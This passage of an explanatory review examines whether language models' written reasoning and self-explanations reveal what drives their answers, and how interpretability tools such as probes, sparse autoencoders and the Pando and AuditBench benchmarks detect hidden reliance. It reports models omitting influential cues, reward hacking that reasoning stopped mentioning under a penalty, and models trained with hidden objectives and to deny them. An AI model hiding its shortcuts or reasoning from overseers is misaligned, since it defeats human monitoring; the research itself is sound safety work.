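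This procedure depends on a heat map to suggest the right feature, and it probably won't suggest a blurred background or a slight difference in contrast. Developers have to list possible shortcuts like these from what they know about how the data was collected. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026), a review of shortcuts in many fields, gives examples such as background textures, scanner properties, hospital identifiers, patterns in prompts and the noise of particular sensors. These are worth testing even if the heat maps look reasonable. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network had sensible heat maps for horses while it was using blank borders to recognise aeroplanes.

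## Can a language model report which features it used?

Users who want to know why a language model gave an answer usually ask the model instead of running a separate explanation procedure. Many current models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have trained some of these models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text so far, and it answers "why?" in the same way. Training favours replies that resemble human writing or earn high ratings, and nobody has a readable record of the computation to check them against. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, note that models' explanations of their answers mimic human ones. If a model labelled a picture "wolf" because of the snow, "it has a long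 muzzle" would still be a likely explanation for it to give. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because the model computes the answer from both the question and the reasoning. But a feature of the question can also affect the answer directly, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

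### Adding a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test of written reasoning in 2023:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to C.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Adding a cue is an intervention on the input, so if the model's answer changes, that is evidence that the model relied on the cue. Turpin and colleagues used cues such as answers attributed to an authority, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Another of their tasks described two people in an ambiguous situation and included weak evidence that a model could cite to justify a stereotyped choice.

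Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, 100 times, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In its explanations, the model cited skills or traits in more than 80% of trials and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

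Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the cue test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of cue. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in these tests mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

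Young repeated the test on 12 publicly downloadable models and found 10,276 cases where a written cue changed the answer. A Claude model judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second system searched for phrases such as "professor said" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Cue | Cases | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
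|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list C as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects C | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key shows C | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue has the second-lowest disclosure rate when a judge scores the reasoning, but the highest under a phrase search. The reasoning probably often mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds. A phrase search counts that as disclosure, but a judge checking whether the argument depends on the professor does not. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Young reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rate was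 higher because the cues were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed. Under the same judge, rates for the 12 models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to model size.

The test can also count correct omissions as failures. Young ran each question once without the cue, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out. If an answer switches to C by chance, the cue didn't cause the switch, so the reasoning is correct to leave it out. Asking each version many times, as in the nurse example, reduces this problem.

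Whether a model discloses a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for cue-related words in the reasoning and the answer separately. Of 10,506 cases, 55.4% had these words only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both, 0.5% only in the answer and 11.8% in neither. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the words appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers.

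Young describes the gap between the models' reasoning and their answers as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so even a single-letter reply counted as an omission. The search words included "consistent" and "evaluation", which long reasoning may contain for unrelated reasons. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### A penalty on written reasoning

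Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what its reasoning mentions. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn higher scores on tasks, and the model can learn to do this through a shortcut such as exploiting a flaw in the grading, which is called reward hacking. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made a model exploit cues more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

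*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

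In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The effect was seen in one small run that was not part of any production model, so its size may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa use this result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

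### Comparing stated reasons with causal effects

A cue test covers one planted feature. Matton and colleagues tested all the main concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, skills and genders. They had another language model rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed, and collected 50 answers to each version. The effect of a concept is

effect = average over the changed versions of *D*(*P′*, *P*), with *D*(*P′*, *P*) = Σ *P′*(*y*) ln[ *P′*(*y*) ÷ *P*(*y*) ].

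Here *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question, and *P′*(*y*) is its probability after the change. *D* is zero if the change makes no difference to the answers. The researchers also measured how often the explanations implied that each concept had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between this frequency and the concept's effect on the answers, so it is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

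One question described a low-income man asking for help with measurements at a bake sale while a rich man checked the oven. The model had to choose who was "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" as an option.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
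| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. The explanations therefore gave the wrong reason for choosing "undetermined", even if avoiding the judgement may be good behaviour.

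GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question and GPT-3.5 scored 0.72. But GPT-3.5's explanations also almost never mentioned wealth, even though swapping the men's wealth made it more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help. The correlation can therefore be high even when the explanations leave out an important feature.

The three models in the study scored between 0.56 and 0.75 on 30 questions about social bias, and between 0.30 and 0.50 on 30 medical exam questions. Their explanations therefore carried some information about what affected their answers, though the scores are imprecise because there were so few questions. For one patient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state, which had the largest effect on the answer, and always mentioned the vital signs, which had little effect. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may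 do better.

### Predicting what the model will do next

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for self-explanations, using a different test. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer can guess that the diagnosis may change for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

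The researchers used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real tables of data on subjects such as health and income. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

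gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible account of the case might produce a positive gain, so a gain does not prove that an explanation describes the model's own computation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's explanations with ones from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

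| Models being predicted | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, which is evidence that they contain some information outsiders lack. But the other model's explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no access to the original computation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what other capable models would also say about a case.

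Some explanations were also badly wrong. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men.

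The models in these tests had no clear reason to misreport. Researchers can train a model to give false explanations, as they did for the Pando benchmark, so a model that scores well in ordinary use might still mislead when it has an incentive to.

Some self-explanations are easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for a small edit to the input that would change their answer. Researchers can make the edit and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. The share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the largest models on their own test.

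### Reasoning that helps produce the answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test confuses an incomplete account with a false one. Reasoning that never mentions a cue may still be part of how the cue changes the answer. To measure this, they mixed questions and reasoning from runs with and without the cue. Write *p*(question, reasoning) for the probability of the answer that the cue favours. Then, averaged over questions,

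direct effect = *p*(with cue, original reasoning) − *p*(without cue, original reasoning)

effect through reasoning = *p*(without cue, new reasoning) − *p*(without cue, original reasoning),

where the new reasoning is what the model wrote when it saw the cue. Suppose the original probability is 10%. If adding only the cue raises it to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points. If substituting only the new reasoning raises it to 35%, the effect through reasoning is 25 points.

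With the professor cue, the effect through reasoning differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore affected the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards, but a reader still cannot tell from the text whether the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many reasoning texts per question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single texts are merely incomplete. But users normally read one text, and if the samples were independent, a 13% chance of disclosure in each would produce that figure. For cues in tags or visual marks, extra samples hardly raised the chance that the small models would mention the cue.

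Written reasoning should be more informative when the model needs it to reach its answer. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results to use later. Without them, it would get the answer wrong. But a model can follow a cue that names the answer without writing any reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the reasoning was needed by replacing it with three dots. Among cases where the reasoning had not mentioned the cue, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings and up to 72% in one. Where the answer stayed the same, the model had not needed the text to reach it.

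Reasoning can also help people monitor a model even if it doesn't name every influence on the model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken opinion, in models that handle images and text. In single exchanges, the rates of sycophancy in the reasoning and in the answers differed by an average of only 1.39 percentage points. Someone reading the reasoning would usually see the model give in, though the text might not name the user's pressure as the cause.

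The argument from necessity also depends on how developers build their models. *anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI is using "recurrent depth", a technique that can make written reasoning less faithful. Such a network can pass its internal values through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to the report, the technique had not caused any observed problem in OpenAI's Astra model.

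## Does examining a network's internals show what it relies on?

When a model reasons without writing anything down, people can check its reasoning only by looking at the numbers inside it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason the company needs ways to inspect a model's internals.

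A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from neurons, single units that each compute one number, the activation, from the list as it stands. If *h* is the list, *a* is a neuron's activation and *w* is a fixed list of weights belonging to that neuron, the neuron's effect is

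*h* → *h* + *a* × *w*.

Anyone with the model's files can record all of these numbers for a given text, or overwrite any of them and let the computation continue. Working out what the numbers stand for is harder.

### Probes

A probe predicts a feature from the internal values at one layer. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a loan applicant is under 25, it is usually a weighted sum that a second formula turns into a probability:

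*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*v* · *h* + *b*))).

Researchers fit a probe's weights *v* and constant *b* to labelled examples. According to Barez and colleagues, between about 2016 and 2019 researchers used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in language models' activations, and compiled a long list of what they found.

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the network's activations can extract the information, but the model may not rely on it, as with verb tense in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore describes probes as detecting correlations in a network's activations rather than causal variables. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the feature may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

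### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only features that somebody has thought to label. One could look for others by checking what activates each neuron, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues put forward in 2022, offers an explanation. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern of values across several neurons, and different features share neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three backgrounds in a photograph:

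| Background | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rock | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover the amount of snow, a later layer can multiply the two activations by the numbers in the snow row and add the products. The result is 1 for a picture with snow and −0.5 for a picture with grass or rock, and a ReLU unit turns the negative result into zero. If a picture contains both snow and rock, the activations are 0.5 and −0.87, and snow and rock each come out as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore does little harm if the features rarely occur together. But anyone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it varies with all three backgrounds.

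A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing. It computes a long list of feature activations *z* from the internal values *x*, and then rebuilds *x* from them:

*x̂* = Σ *zⱼdⱼ* + *b*,

where *dⱼ* is the direction for feature *j*. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × Σ |*zⱼ*|.

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second penalises using many features at once. The list of features is typically 16 to 64 times as long as *x*. After training, people or another language model label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Researchers have found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology this way.

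If the method works, it shows that people can approximate a model's internal values as a sum of a few features they can name. It does not show whether the model computes with those features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example combined about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, all set to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

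In the more realistic version of the data, some features were much more common than others. Each of the four autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance, which would normally count as a good result, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design found 3 of the 3,200. The shortcut a developer is looking for is often rare, such as a tag on 1% of X-rays, and an autoencoder could miss it even if it rebuilds the network's values well.

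Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random values throughout training. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned the model's features, the ordinary ones should score much higher.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
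|---|---|---|
| How accurately it rebuilds the internal values | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How interpretable its features are, by automated scoring | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well editing features changes chosen facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are so close that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found features the model uses. Trained autoencoders may still find some, since one of the partly random versions could also learn a good deal. It allowed each direction to move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can do this and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target.

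Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare the field's difficulties to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against stated alternatives.

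### Interventions on internal values

Researchers test reliance directly by overwriting an internal value and checking whether the output changes. They can replace the value with zero (zero ablation), its average over many texts (mean ablation), or its value on another text (resampling or patching). In steering, they instead add a chosen direction to the internal values to push the output one way.

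The choice of replacement can change the result, as it did with grey squares on photographs. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

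Yavuz found no sign that the 12 neurons carried any information about Paris in particular. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, and giving them the values they had on other capital questions hardly changed the preference. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that the later layers need, so the effect of zeroing them isn't good evidence that they carry the answers.

An intervention also doesn't show what an internal value represents. A researcher who wants to show from a network's internals that it relies on snow has to show both that some internal value tracks the presence of snow and that changing this value changes the output. Changing the snow in the picture is simpler, when possible. Internal interventions are more useful for concepts that are hard to edit in the input, such as whether a conversation is a test.

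### The Pando benchmark

Tools that examine a network's internals are hard to compare on ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain what those models rely on. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models on rules they had created. Each model answers yes or no to cases described by ten named fields, in one of three settings: buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. The correct answer comes from a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, a model might answer "yes" to violating a policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, and ignore the other seven fields.

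A third of the models learned to follow their answer with a true explanation, a third learned to follow it with a false one that cited only fields outside the rule, and the rest learned to give answers alone. Zhong and colleagues varied the explanations because of a problem they call the elicitation confounder. If a model will state its rule when asked, an investigator with an internal tool may succeed just by asking, and the success will be wrongly attributed to the tool.

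They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Write *I* for the amount of information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the investigator already has from examples and explanations. Then even an ideal investigator's accuracy can improve by at most

√(*I* ÷ 2).

If *I* is 0.02 (in natural units), the improvement is at most 10 percentage points. If the tool only provides information already in the model's explanation, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help.

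In the experiments, GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the model's answers and one tool's output for each case, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other cases. Two of the tools, gradients and relevance patching, score each field by its effect on the output. Relevance patching passes scores backwards through the network using rules like those of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tag. The logit lens translates the values at a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last. Circuit tracing replaces parts of the network with more readable substitutes and follows how their features affect one another.

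The table shows the percentage of new cases predicted correctly. The last column is a score for naming the fields in the rule. The score is 100% only if the investigator names every field the model uses and no others.

| Given in addition to ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Naming fields (no explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
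| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

When models' explanations of themselves were truthful, reading them worked best. When the explanations were false or missing, gradients and relevance patching improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of these three cases.

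Relevance patching improved the naming of fields much more than it improved predictions. For trees that use four fields, it raised the naming score from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tree of this size contains 15 questions, many with a numerical cut-off, and ten examples give little information about where the cut-offs lie. The naming score is the more relevant result for someone who only wants to know which features a model uses.

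Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that did not use the models' internals. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among those trees. Its accuracy was 77.1% on models without explanations. On models with false explanations, its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching. Knowing that the rule was a decision tree therefore helped nearly as much as the best internal tool, but an auditor of an ordinary model would not know the form of its rule.

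### Why most of the tools failed

To find out what the tools were measuring, Zhong and colleagues took each tool's scores for five fields in 80 of the car-buying models. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores they could explain by knowing which field was scored, and how much more they could explain by also knowing whether that field was part of the model's rule.

| Tool | Variation due to which field it is | Further variation due to whether the rule uses it |
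|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, raw activations | 10% | 2% |

The logit lens, for instance, might give a car's colour a high score in every model, whether or not the model's rule uses colour. The score correctly shows that the network represents colour, but not whether colour matters to the output. Similarly, decoding a feature with a probe doesn't show that the model relies on it. Gradients do better because they measure how the output responds to a change.

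Pando's models are small, with about 2 billion parameters, and their planted rules are short and expressed in named fields. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. That is plausible, but other researchers had trained the autoencoders before Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the models, so the autoencoders may have lacked features for the new rules.

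The investigators also could not choose their ten cases. An auditor who can send any input to a model can run one case, then change each of its ten fields in turn. Those 11 runs show directly which single fields the answer depends on in that case. So Pando compares the tools when the simplest test is unavailable.

An AI agent tried to improve the investigator by testing 78 versions over about 25 hours, at a cost of about $600. It gained another one or two points of accuracy over relevance patching but found no new source of information in the network.

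### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

An auditor often has a vaguer question than which of ten fields a model uses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages. Because the successful teams had several kinds of access, the exercise can't show how much examining the model's internals contributed.

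Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested the tools one at a time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

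| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Many passages for the model to continue, written by another AI | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many opening words for the model's replies, written by another AI | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations.

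The best tool's advantage may come partly from how the models were trained. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, which a model may simply reproduce when it continues a passage. Its advantage was much smaller on models trained on conversations. The autoencoder tool also examined features on 50 general prompts, and loyalty to a particular country may have no visible effect on any of them.

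Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced useful evidence on their own didn't necessarily help the investigator. The investigator sometimes made little use of a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. A better investigator might therefore learn more from the same tools for examining a network's internals.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that has had better results. The method trains one language model to describe an internal value in words and another to rebuild the value from the description. Investigators with these descriptions did better on an auditing benchmark than those with alternative tools, and could succeed without the training data. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions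 indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output.

The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their main cases by other methods. If a description is good enough to rebuild an internal value, that is evidence that the value contains the information described, as a successful probe would be. Establishing whether the model's behaviour depended on that information requires an intervention.

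Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking whole networks down into interpretable parts. In the past year, it has moved towards work that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders would be less necessary if people could understand neurons directly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argued that people mostly can. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

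Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image network. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

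Cammarata also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the confusion, the confusion should have persisted, because the new network had no more neurons than the old one.

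For language models, Cammarata's essay gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix subjects first responded to one pattern and then came to respond to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" during training, and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

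The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. It changes with the minimum activation strength one counts and with what one considers a single job.

In a companion paper also from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons (the experts). When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role.

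AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because even an incomplete description can do well on it. Tigges and colleagues mention a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and a description that said only "Colorado" would distinguish most of its passages from random ones. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' activations token by token. Where activations were strong, the simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

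Work at Anthropic suggests the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the output "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

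A label such as "promotes John" describes the neuron's effect on the output but doesn't identify which feature of the question activated it. Shone and Dunlap also agree that facts are spread over many neurons, and that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. They argue that the facts are still readable because the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

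Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons they selected without training generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

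### How many neurons does a model need?

The Goodfire paper's figures on sparsity come from one model. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The models have between 270 million and 35 billion parameters.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
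|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rises about twentyfold. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one block of neurons, the shared expert, untouched. With that block included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%.

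Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different things. A neuron may have a short, accurate description even if the model uses 286,000 neurons to process a token. But nobody could read 286,000 descriptions, and Rudin thought people could handle about seven items at once. A readable explanation of an output would have to identify the few neurons that matter to that output and show that the others don't.

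Another reply concerns the choice of test texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that a theory of neurons should make predictions about unfamiliar situations, since people want interpretability to warn them of behaviour they haven't seen. The post proposes tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. It reports no experiments, so it doesn't settle the matter. A 2.9% rise in average loss could also hide large effects on rare inputs, where a dangerous shortcut might appear.

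Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, give a more cautious estimate in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of at most 128 neurons that are often important together in Llama-3.1-8B. To test a group, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed after an intervention. Their measure, *D*, is the one Matton and colleagues used for answers, except that it weights each token by its original probability. A group passed if removing it changed the output substantially (*D* of at least 0.7) and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers changed the output little (*D* of at most 0.2).

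In one case, six neurons in six layers make words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing them gave a median *D* of 4.99. The median was 0.053 when the researchers instead kept those six, along with four others that are among the most important on more than a fifth of prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

Such groups explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained the contributions of at least twelve layers for 3.3% of new prompts. Most of the groups handle common phrases or make a particular token less likely. Only 3.7% concern retrieval and computation, which are closer to what people want explained. Shilov and colleagues note that their search may have missed other groups, so 10.3% isn't an upper limit.

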